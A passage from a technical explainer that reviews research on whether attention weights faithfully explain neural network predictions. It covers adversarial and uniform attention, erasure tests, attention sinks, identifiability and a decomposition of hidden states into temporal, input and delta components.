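where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the ordinary network, KL is another measure of the difference between two rows of weights, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more reward for distance. The table shows their results, with accuracy as an F1 score, for which 1 is perfect. It also includes networks that they trained with uniform weights.

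| Dataset | Ordinary | Uniform | Adversary | Adversary's distance (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST, single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

The adversaries classified about as well as the ordinary networks, with attention weights more than half the maximum distance from theirs. The objection was fair, but the result largely held. The effect was smaller than in the item-by-item search, because the trained adversaries could not move their weights as far for a given change in output.

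Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word without its context. On the IMDb reviews, this network scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights from the ordinary recurrent network, and only 0.700 with weights from an adversary. They took this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

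It probably does, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversaries. Their weights were further from the ordinary ones than those of the adversaries in the table, and on the diabetes notes the adversary's own score had already dropped to 0.690. The test also favours weights that mark informative words, which a faithful matrix doesn't have to do. An adversary could collect its evidence in the hidden state at an uninformative word and attend there. Its weights would then correctly show which hidden state the adversary was using, but they would be useless to a network that processes words separately.

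### Whether a second explanation discredits the first

The other objection was that finding an alternative explanation doesn't make the original one false. Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and "badly acted". Weight on either phrase could produce the same verdict, but the network may still have relied on "dull". Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but maintained that a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that people who want to understand how inputs lead to outputs can reasonably demand a unique explanation, and that the adversaries they had found should make such people cautious.

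The claim that an attention matrix reflects an alignment mechanism is narrower, because it is only about what one trained network does with one input. Another network that reaches the same answer with different attention weights doesn't refute it.

To judge how surprising an alternative set of weights is, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On the SST sentences, the weights were similar across the networks, so an adversary with very different weights is a real departure from normal variation. On notes from patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely across the networks, so a distant adversary is less surprising there.

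The uniform weights in the table are the other baseline. Training with uniform weights lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later tests, noting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but the small drops show only that a network could perform almost as well without selective attention. A network that has learned to use attention may still depend on it.

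### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states, not the input words, by their importance to the output. Their networks classified reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others so that the context vector wouldn't shrink towards zero, and checked whether the classification changed. Then they repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight.

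In networks with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, the classification stayed the same both when the largest attention weight was removed and when a random one was removed in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. In 7.6% to 12.2% of cases, only removing the largest weight changed it, and the reverse was much rarer. So the largest weight usually marks a sentence that is more important than average, but removing it usually doesn't change the classification. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because the evidence is repeated. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

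They also removed weights one after another until the classification changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the order given by the weights with the order given by gradients, this time computed for the weights instead of the input words. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test items. In networks trained without an encoder, where each position represented only its own word, the classification changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Context mixing therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the attention order's poor performance.

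Deleting the word itself gives a similar result. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) removed the most heavily weighted word from the input of classifiers with five kinds of encoder, including the transformer BERT. On average, this changed the classification in 8.4% of cases with one common way of computing attention scores and 5.4% with another. The paper also describes work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who penalised attention to words known to be relevant and found that performance hardly suffered.

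An erasure test should also record the direction of the change. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how a model's confidence in its answer changed when they removed the most heavily weighted part of the input. If that part supported the answer, confidence should fall. In models that answer questions about pictures, it often rose. The weights had picked out an influential region, but that region counted against the answer they were supposed to explain. Raw attention weights were among the worst of the nine explanation methods tested, which is unsurprising because a weight can't be negative and so can't mark evidence against an answer.

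### Why the task matters

All these tests used tasks with a single decision at the end, and Jain and Wallace had deliberately excluded translation. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) changed the weights in recurrent networks for three kinds of task. The table shows some of the resulting changes in performance, in percentage points of accuracy or, for translation, BLEU points.

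| Task | Dataset | Ordinary score | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, without retraining | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one text | AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Classify one text | IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Compare two sentences | SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Answer questions on a text | CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translate English–German | Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

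Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is only a gate, which scales each word by a rule that depends on nothing outside the text. They conclude that its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. That doesn't follow, since a gate that excluded the word "terrible" could well change the prediction. Their IMDb results also count against it. Networks trained with uniform weights lost only 0.8 points, but ordinary networks lost 6.3 when the researchers imposed uniform weights after training. This suggests that networks trained with attention make some use of it, even though the task hardly requires it.

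The large drops in accuracy on sentence pairs also need careful interpretation. In SNLI, the network has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In this design, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence can affect the answer only by changing the weights. Making the weights uniform therefore removes the second sentence's influence, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This drop shows that the output depends on the weights, which the design already guarantees. It isn't evidence that the weights fall on the words a person would pick.

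Translation is different because the decoder has to choose which input words to use at each step. Replacing a trained network's attention weights with uniform ones lowered its BLEU score from 31.3 to 1.9. A network trained with uniform weights from the start still reached 20.9, so a network can learn other ways to do much of what attention does.

Vashishth and colleagues also permuted the weights in transformers, where self-attention builds the hidden states themselves. This substantially hurt performance on all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts. Chaszczewicz (2023) reviewed these conflicting results in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and concluded that attention is not guaranteed to work as an explanation across all tasks.

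### Translation one word at a time

A drop in BLEU doesn't show which words depend on the weights. When the weights are wrong at every step, an early mistake is fed back into the decoder and causes later ones. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this by changing the weights for one output word at a time and then letting the original translation continue. They used a recurrent network that translates German into English, and counted how often it still produced the same word, both for function words (words such as "the" and "of", punctuation and the end marker) and for content words (all the others).

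| Change to the weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Permute | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Zero the largest and rescale | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |
| Set all weights to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights can't reliably explain the network's decisions. They point out that three simple changes can't find every alternative, so 68% and 21% are minimums. Yet their results for content words support the matrix quite well. Removing the largest weight changed 85% of these words, and keeping only the largest preserved 83%, so the most heavily weighted state was usually both necessary and sufficient to produce the word. But "course" and "thank", two of the content words preserved most often, are easy to guess from the English already written.

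The decoder relies less on the source for function words, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà's transformer does for prepositions, but only 9% of them stayed the same when the context vector was empty, and all of those were commas. The end marker stayed the same in 94% of cases, and Moradi and colleagues suggest that hidden units that track the sentence's length produce it. A researcher would therefore learn little from the attention matrix about why a translation stopped too early.

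In their most striking example, the German "alle verfügbar machen", the network still translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" when "verfügbar" had no weight and its neighbour "alle" had the most. As with "was" and "waste", the network may have got the same information from the neighbouring position, so the example may be less damning than it looks.

### Language models in 2026

Recent tests on transformers more often cut particular connections than shuffle a whole row. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) is the clearest positive case. Small transformers learned to close nested brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. In one layer, the correct bracket received at least 98% of the weight. Blocking that connection made accuracy on distant brackets collapse, whereas blocking a random connection lowered it by only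 0.014. The output clearly depends on the connection, but the random control is weak because a random connection carries almost no weight when one position has nearly all of it.

The same approach works on ordinary prompts. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that, in multiple-choice questions with the text before the answer options, blocking attention from the options to the text lowered accuracy by 26.8% on average. This shows that the models need that attention, but it doesn't show which words matter.

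In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried adding attention instead. They added a fixed amount to the pre-softmax scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer and head of four language models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. At the strongest setting, attention to these positions rose by 16% to 24% relative to its original level. In OPT-1.3B, for example, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They confirmed this increase only for words five tokens back.

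GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones. LLaMA-3B lost up to 5.0 points, though that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

The evidence for this is weak. The change in attention was small, so a null result isn't surprising. It is also unclear how far, if at all, the outcome measured behaviour, because the effects are changes in "degradation". The formula given for that term measures how attention falls off with distance, and the description of this experiment doesn't give a different one.

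Their second argument goes wrong in a simpler way. They tested how well the models could retrieve a name from 80 tokens back, and OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials against 58.5% for LLaMA-1B. Dangal and Shakya write that this is the opposite of what the attention figures would predict. But attention had fallen less in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-1B, by 81.7% against 89.7%, so the model whose attention held up better also retrieved better. (Two models that differ in many other ways can't establish a connection either.)

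*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence against using the amount of attention to judge a passage's influence. Of several passages inserted into a model's prompt, the one that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. The comparison covers only 36 matched cases and one layer, and the researchers observed the attention weights without changing them.

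In these models, removing the attention to a step may not remove all of its influence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets attention to one step of a model's written reasoning to zero and rescales the rest, much as Serrano and Smith did with sentences. The paper describes this as an approximation, because the keys and values of later steps were computed with the removed step in place. If those of step 5 already contain the result of step 2, removing the attention to step 2 may change the output little, even if step 2 was important.

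A design in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) separates the weights from the vectors they multiply. It takes two runs of a model, one with supportive source text and one with conflicting text, and transfers material from the supportive run into the other in three ways: the weights alone, the values alone, or both. If the weights differ between the runs by $\Delta A$ and the values by $\Delta V$, the full change in what one position contributes is

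$$(A + \Delta A)(V + \Delta V) - AV = \Delta A\, V + A\, \Delta V + \Delta A\, \Delta V$$

The first term is the effect of changing only the weights, and the second is the effect of changing only the values. The third appears only when both change, so the first two need not add up to the total effect. If transferring the weights alone changes the output little and transferring the values changes it a lot, the runs differ mainly in what the attended positions contain, and their heat maps would look much the same.

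## Measuring what is carried from the attended position

The effect of an attention weight depends on the vector it multiplies. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, so it contributes a vector of length 0.09. Another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2, so it contributes a vector of length 0.2. A heat map of the weights would show the first position as nine times as bright, even though it contributes less than half as much.

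### Weight times vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a measure for transformers. It replaces each weight in the matrix with the length of what the position contributes:

1. For input position $j$, compute the value and apply the head's share of the layer's output projection. This gives the transformed value $f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)W^O$.
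2. Multiply it by the attention weight. The head's output for position $i$ is exactly the sum of these products, $y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$.
3. Take the length of each product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.
4. To combine the heads in a layer, add their products for the same pair of positions and then take the length. Vectors from different heads can cancel, and adding up their lengths would hide this.

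In a simple recurrent network with attention, the encoder's hidden states are the values. In the "champ" example, the contributions have lengths of 0.09 for "the", 0.11 for "green" and 1.19 for "field", so the brightest cell also marks the largest contribution.

In BERT, a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the model on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the marker separating two paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little. For this marker, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed value was −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. For ordinary words it was only −0.06. The transformed values were also shorter for common words. Their length had a correlation of 0.75 with the word's frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word, while the weights had almost no correlation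 with it (0.06). A heat map of the weights therefore doesn't show that words like "the" contribute less.

The researchers also trained a German-to-English transformer five times and extracted word alignments from it. The table gives the average alignment error rate (lower is better).

| Row paired with each word | Layer | Weights | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | Best | 47.7 | 41.4 |
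| Its own | Mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The following one | Best | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| The following one | Mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The best result, 25.0, lies between fast-align's 28.4 and GIZA++'s 21.0. Much of the gain probably comes from discounting the end marker. Using each word's own row, Ferrando and Costa-jussà got a slightly larger improvement just by ignoring the sentence's two end positions.

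The layer with the largest average contribution was also the best aligner with the following row, so a researcher could find it without hand-made links. But choosing a layer by the same rule with each word's own row gave an error rate of 83.0. A large contribution therefore doesn't show that a layer aligns the word the network is about to write.

### Attention sinks

The separator and the end marker are attention sinks, positions that draw heavy weight from many other positions almost regardless of the text. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks in language models, image models and models that combine the two. In decoder-only language models, the sink is usually the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that a standard model put an average of 46.7% of its attention weight on the first token across its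 layers, and 83% in one layer.

The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add can't set them all to zero. It can instead put nearly all the weight on a position whose value vector is almost zero. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains why the first token works well for this. Every later position can attend to it, and its hidden state doesn't depend on the text that follows because it can't attend to later positions.

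Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In the task he analysed, the network must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors, excluding the start marker, at a trigger token, and zero at every other position. Any one-layer softmax network that does this accurately enough must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger.

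The proof works by contradiction. If the network put noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero, the values of those tokens would have to be almost zero, and the network could then not recover their average at the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructed a network that solves the task without a sink by using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to 1.

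This is strong evidence that softmax can cause sinks, but it comes from one artificial task. Heads in real models sometimes behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and attends to the first position on Wikipedia text.

Other sinks contribute a good deal. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process images as a sequence of patches and found two kinds of sink that look the same on a heat map. In one, the value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length. In the other, its length was normal and the head added nearly the same vector to every position, which they call broadcasting.

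They checked the difference by changing the values directly. Setting a near-zero value to exactly zero hardly changed the model's final representations, whereas doing the same to a broadcast value changed them substantially. But when they replaced a broadcast value with one from a sink in another image, the change was much smaller than with an ordinary value. In the heads they tested, then, the broadcast vector affected the output but was mostly the same for every image, so it carried little information about the particular input.

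Blocking attention to a sink with a near-zero value was also disruptive, presumably because the weight then moved to positions with ordinary values. Tests that remove the largest weight can therefore mislead, because the output may change a lot even though the sink contributed almost nothing. Likewise, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that a language model processing a long stream of text collapses when it drops the first few tokens from its memory.

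### Architectures without sinks

Qiu and colleagues gave each head a gate, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current hidden state. With the gate, a head can add nothing without a sink. The first token's share of the attention weight fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model's performance improved slightly. This fits the softmax explanation well.

Removing one sink doesn't necessarily make the whole matrix easier to interpret, though. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with such gates, near-zero sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway for information that every position needs, and a training penalty for carrying that information through attention. This reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. Qiu and colleagues measured the weight on the first token, so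 their figures don't rule out a similar shift to other positions in language models.

### Treating sinks before reading the matrix

A researcher can find out what kind of sink a matrix contains, and then separate it from the rest:

1. Average each position's weight over many rows and many inputs. A position that scores high whatever the text is probably a sink.
2. Compare the length of its transformed value with the lengths at other positions.
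3. Set that value to zero without changing any weights, and check whether the output changes.
4. Report the sink's share of the weight, and show the other weights separately.

Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the rest can mislead. Suppose a row has 0.97 on the start marker, 0.02 on "field" and 0.01 on everything else. After rescaling, "field" has a weight of 0.67 and looks like a strong alignment, although the head was almost inactive. At its original weight of 0.02, "field" would need an unusually long vector to contribute much.

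Papi and colleagues standardised the weights within each time frame before comparing them with saliency maps, so that a frame with heavy weight for every word no longer dominated the correlation. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) took logarithms of the weights, because a few tokens had most of the weight and their pattern-recognition model couldn't learn from the raw matrices. Both methods make faint patterns easier to see. Neither accounts for the value vectors, and the rescaled weights are no longer the proportions in which the head mixes those vectors.

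### Different weights, the same result

Even without a sink, different attention weights can produce the same head output. For example, if three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) give 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2, and the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2. Later parts of the network receive the same number whether the middle position has 40% of the weight or 80%. These weights are not identifiable, meaning that the head's output and values do not determine them uniquely.

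Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved when this must happen. Let $n$ be the number of input positions and $d$ the head dimension, the number of entries in each value. To leave the output the same, a change to the $n$ weights has to satisfy $d$ equations, one per entry. It also has to sum to zero, so that the weights still sum to 1. When $n > d + 1$, at least

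$$n - d - 1$$

independent directions of change remain. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, this leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction, which moves weight from the middle position equally to the other two, or the reverse. The "champ" example, with two-entry states, leaves none. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so their weights stop being unique at 66 tokens at the latest. A head with 128 dimensions that attends over 4,096 tokens has at least 3,967 free directions.

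Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that this argument has a gap, because the head must also be able to compute the alternative weights from queries and keys. With 64-dimensional keys, the matrix of scores before softmax has rank at most 64, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of at most 64 of them. The researchers built 1,000 alternative matrices for each of a set of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, following Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

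The correction makes the weights more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues thought, but not unique. Randomly constructed alternatives would probably fail such a strict condition even if other alternatives satisfied it. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider ordinary attention weights prone to non-uniqueness. They also built a version with 512-dimensional values. Its weights stayed unique up to about 380 tokens, and it classified text about as well as the ordinary design or better.

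### Projections that remove the ambiguity

Brunner and colleagues proposed a different remedy, effective attention, which removes the part of each attention row that becomes zero when multiplied by the values, so rows with the same output become identical. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers, consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator contributes little.

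The resulting weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) modified the projection so that the weights sum to 1, and called the result efficient attention. Here are both methods applied to the earlier example.

| Weights | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible row | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 2 |
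| Another possible row | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 2 |
| Effective attention for either | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.429 | 2 |
| Efficient attention for either | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2 |

Naim and Asher's weights can be negative, although they also claim to prove otherwise. With the same three values, the row (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

The larger problem is that both projections discard the information a researcher wants about the mechanism. If the network put 80% of its weight on the middle position, neither projected row shows that. A projected row describes what all the equivalent rows have in common, which helps a researcher decide which features of a heat map could have affected the output but doesn't show how this network computed its result.

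### Bracket languages

Networks trained on the same task can also learn very different attention matrices. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* by training two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets. Each sequence had fewer than 28 brackets, of two types and nested up to four deep. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after "[" the only closing bracket allowed is "]". The obvious method is to attend to that open bracket. All the networks predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not have the expected attention pattern.

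A network can track brackets through its values instead of its attention weights. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with a simplified first layer can predict perfectly at any length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer's sum. What remains then depends on the brackets that are still open. Even uniform attention can satisfy this condition, and networks they trained with uniform weights were more than 99% accurate. A heat map of such a network would be equally bright everywhere and would show nothing about brackets.

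To measure how much the patterns varied, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the resulting matrices on one sequence of 16 brackets. The average squared distance was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without, against 2.85 for random matrices. The heat maps and the uniform networks are better evidence than this comparison, because random rows spread their weight thinly and so lie fairly close together. Matrices with sharply focused rows could be about ten times as far apart. With a simplified first layer and one particular way of encoding the brackets, the distance was only 0.24, so the amount of variation also depends on the design.

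The networks were much less accurate on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets than on short ones, so their high accuracy on short sequences also doesn't show that they had learned the same rule. An extra training objective that encouraged matched pairs to cancel improved their accuracy on the long sequences.

These results show that the algorithm can't be read from the matrix alone, since a network can have a tidy pattern without using the obvious method, or a flat pattern and still use some method. But they leave open what a particular trained network does, because on a given input it uses one specific matrix and set of values. The small transformers in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, for example, did depend on attending to the correct bracket. Wen and colleagues accept that interpretable patterns can emerge, though they suggest these may be infrequent.

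### Whether the attended vector favours the expected word

The length of a contribution doesn't show which output word it supports. To find out, a researcher can take the dot product of the contribution with the output layer's weight vector for the expected word, then subtract its dot product with the weight vector for a competitor. Suppose that in the "champ" example the output layer's weight vector for "champ" minus its weight vector for "vert" is (−1, 3).

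| Input word | Weight | State | State · (−1, 3) | Push towards "champ" over "vert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.042 | (2, −1) | −5 | −0.21 |
| green | 0.114 | (1, 0) | −1 | −0.11 |
| field | 0.844 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.69 |

Here "field" supplies all the advantage for "champ". If its state were (1, −1) and its weight the same, its contribution would be just as long but would push towards "vert" by 3.38. Like the length of a contribution, Papi and colleagues' saliency map of the encoder states doesn't show whether the expected word gains or loses probability.

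This calculation is exact only when the context vector feeds directly into the output layer. In a deep transformer, later layers transform the contribution, so the product captures only its direct effect. The researcher can then replace the vector and run the rest of the network, for example by replacing the transformed value at "field" with the one at "garden" in "the green garden" while keeping all the weights unchanged. If the position supplies the noun, "jardin" should become more likely and "champ" less likely. If both words keep roughly the same probability, the position may be supplying something more general, such as that a noun comes next.

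A successful replacement doesn't show that the information came only from the word at that position. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states mix in more context in deeper layers, although the original word usually remains the largest single contributor.

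## Splitting hidden states into position, input and remainder

To find out why "field" scored highly for "champ", a researcher has to examine the two hidden states whose dot product is that score. Changing the weights or measuring the attended vectors doesn't explain where the score came from. Aitken and colleagues split each hidden state into a part that depends on its position, a part that depends on the word there, and a remainder. The score is then a sum of dot products between these parts, so a researcher can see whether position or content made it high.

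### The procedure

These are the steps for the encoder:

1. Run the trained network on a test set and save every hidden state, with its position and its word.
2. Discard any states that come after the end of a sentence. Otherwise the padding that fills out short sentences would distort the averages.
3. Average the remaining states at each position. This average is the temporal component of that position.
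4. Subtract from each state the temporal component of its position.
5. For each word, average the results over all its occurrences, wherever they are. This average is the word's input component.
6. Subtract the input component too. What is left is the delta component.

Let $h^E_{t,m}$ be the encoder's state at position $t$ of sentence $m$, $T_m$ the length of that sentence, $N_t$ the number of sentences with at least $t$ words, and $n_x$ the number of times word $x$ occurs. Then the temporal and input components are

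$$\mu^E_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{m:\,T_m \ge t} h^E_{t,m} \qquad\qquad \chi^E_x = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{(t,m):\,x_{t,m}=x}\left(h^E_{t,m} - \mu^E_t\right)$$

and every state is the sum of three parts:

$$h^E_t = \mu^E_t + \chi^E_x + \Delta h^E_t$$

This equation holds for any network, because the delta component is whatever makes the sum correct. The split is informative when the delta component is small, or when only a few of the products matter.

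The decoder's states split in the same way into $\mu^D_s$, $\chi^D_y$ and $\Delta h^D_s$. The decoder's input $y$ is the word it has just produced, so when it is about to produce "champ", its input component is the one for "le".

### Why the parts might add up

The motive comes from the attention-only network, which adds a position vector $p_t$ to each word's vector. If its encoder were linear, its hidden state would be

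$$F(0, x_t + p_t) = F(0, x_t) + F(0, p_t)$$

One term depends only on the word and the other only on the position. Aitken and colleagues note that the input and temporal components would then capture these two terms exactly. Averaging over sentences at position $t$ gives $F(0, p_t)$ plus the contribution of an average word. If the mix of words is the same at every position, subtracting this average leaves the difference between each word's contribution and the average word's, with no remainder.

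Real encoders are not linear, so the size of the delta component partly measures how far a network departs from the linear case. The approach resembles two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effects of two factors on a measurement. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) makes the same comparison for a related split in transformers.

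### Nine products

Since both hidden states have three parts, their dot product has nine terms:

$$a_{st} = (\mu^D_s + \chi^D_y + \Delta h^D_s)\cdot(\mu^E_t + \chi^E_x + \Delta h^E_t)$$

In the "champ" example, the decoder's state was (1, 2), the state at "field" was (1, 1), and the score was 3. Suppose the two states split as follows, again with invented values.

| | Encoder temporal (1, 0) | Encoder input (1, 1) | Encoder delta (−1, 0) |
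|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder temporal (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Decoder input (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decoder delta (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The nine products add up to 3. For a given decoder state, the products in the encoder's temporal column stay the same if "field" is replaced by another word. Those in the input column depend on the word and move with it, and those in the delta column may depend on the word, its position and the rest of the sentence. A product's column therefore shows whether it would keep a bright cell in place or move it when the words are rearranged.

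To compare the products, Aitken and colleagues define the share of product $I$ as

$$A^{(I)}_{st} = \frac{\left|a^{(I)}_{st}\right|}{\sum_{J=1}^{9}\left|a^{(J)}_{st}\right|}$$

The shares use absolute values because the products can be positive or negative. In the table, the absolute values add up to 9, so the product of the two temporal components has a share of 1/9, or 11%, and the product of the decoder's temporal component with the encoder's input component has 22%. Much of the total cancels out, which the shares don't show, so it helps to report the signed products as well.

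In a network with learned queries and keys, the same expansion applies after projection by the query matrix $Q$ and the key matrix $K$, so the product of the temporal components becomes $(Q\mu^D_s)\cdot(K\mu^E_t)$. The paper's formula for the score has the value vector where the key vector belongs. This must be an error, because the paper allows values and queries to have different numbers of entries, and its later expression for the temporal product uses the key matrix.

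### Two networks with the same matrix

Suppose two networks read the letters A and B in either order. One, the positional network, replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet, so AB becomes 1 2 and BA becomes 2 1. The other, the content network, sorts the letters, so both inputs become AB. Both networks have the same encoder, whose states have one entry for position and one for the letter.

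| Letter | Encoder state in first position | Encoder state in second position |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The positional network's decoder has the state (2, 0) at the first output and (−2, 0) at the second, while the content network's decoder has (0, 2) and then (0, −2). For the input AB, both networks have scores of 2 and −2 in the first row and −2 and 2 in the second, so their attention matrices are identical, with 0.982 on the diagonal and 0.018 elsewhere.

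In a test set with equal numbers of AB and BA, the average encoder state is (1, 0) at the first position and (−1, 0) at the second. These averages are the temporal components. Subtracting them leaves the input components, (0, 1) for every A and (0, −1) for every B, and the delta components are zero. Each decoder's state at a given step is the same for every input, so it consists entirely of the temporal component. Only two of the nine products can be nonzero, and the table gives them for the first output.

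| Network | Input | $\mu^D \cdot \mu^E$ at positions 1 and 2 | $\mu^D \cdot \chi^E$ at positions 1 and 2 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | AB | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0.982, 0.018 |
| Content | AB | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0.982, 0.018 |
| Positional | BA | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0.982, 0.018 |
| Content | BA | 0, 0 | −2, 2 | 0.018, 0.982 |

For AB, the networks have the same heat maps but different splits. From the split, we can also predict that the content network's bright cell will move when the letters swap places, which it does in the last row.

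The content network matches by content, but its scores come from the decoder's temporal component. At the first step the decoder always has to match an A, so what it matches depends only on the step. A temporal component on the decoder's side therefore doesn't mean the network attends to a fixed position. With more letters, the letter to find next depends on the input. Accordingly, in the sorting network that Aitken and colleagues trained, the largest product was between the decoder's delta component and the encoder's input component.

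Swapping the letters would have been enough to distinguish two networks this simple. The split is more useful when position and content both contribute to a score, because it shows how much each adds.

### Diagnostics

**Size of the delta component.** Aitken and colleagues judge this from plots. They draw each encoder state without its temporal component and check whether the points for one word cluster around its input component. The plots show only two of the directions in which the states vary, so a number is a useful addition. One that the paper doesn't use is

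$$\frac{\sum \lVert \Delta h^E_t \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h^E_t - \mu^E_t \rVert^2}$$

with both sums over every state in the test set. It's 0 if the word explains everything that position leaves over, and 1 if the word explains none of it.

Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. If the decoder's states are nearly all temporal component, and that component is orthogonal to the encoder's input and delta components, the words have almost no effect on the scores. Aitken and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in the letters-to-numbers task.

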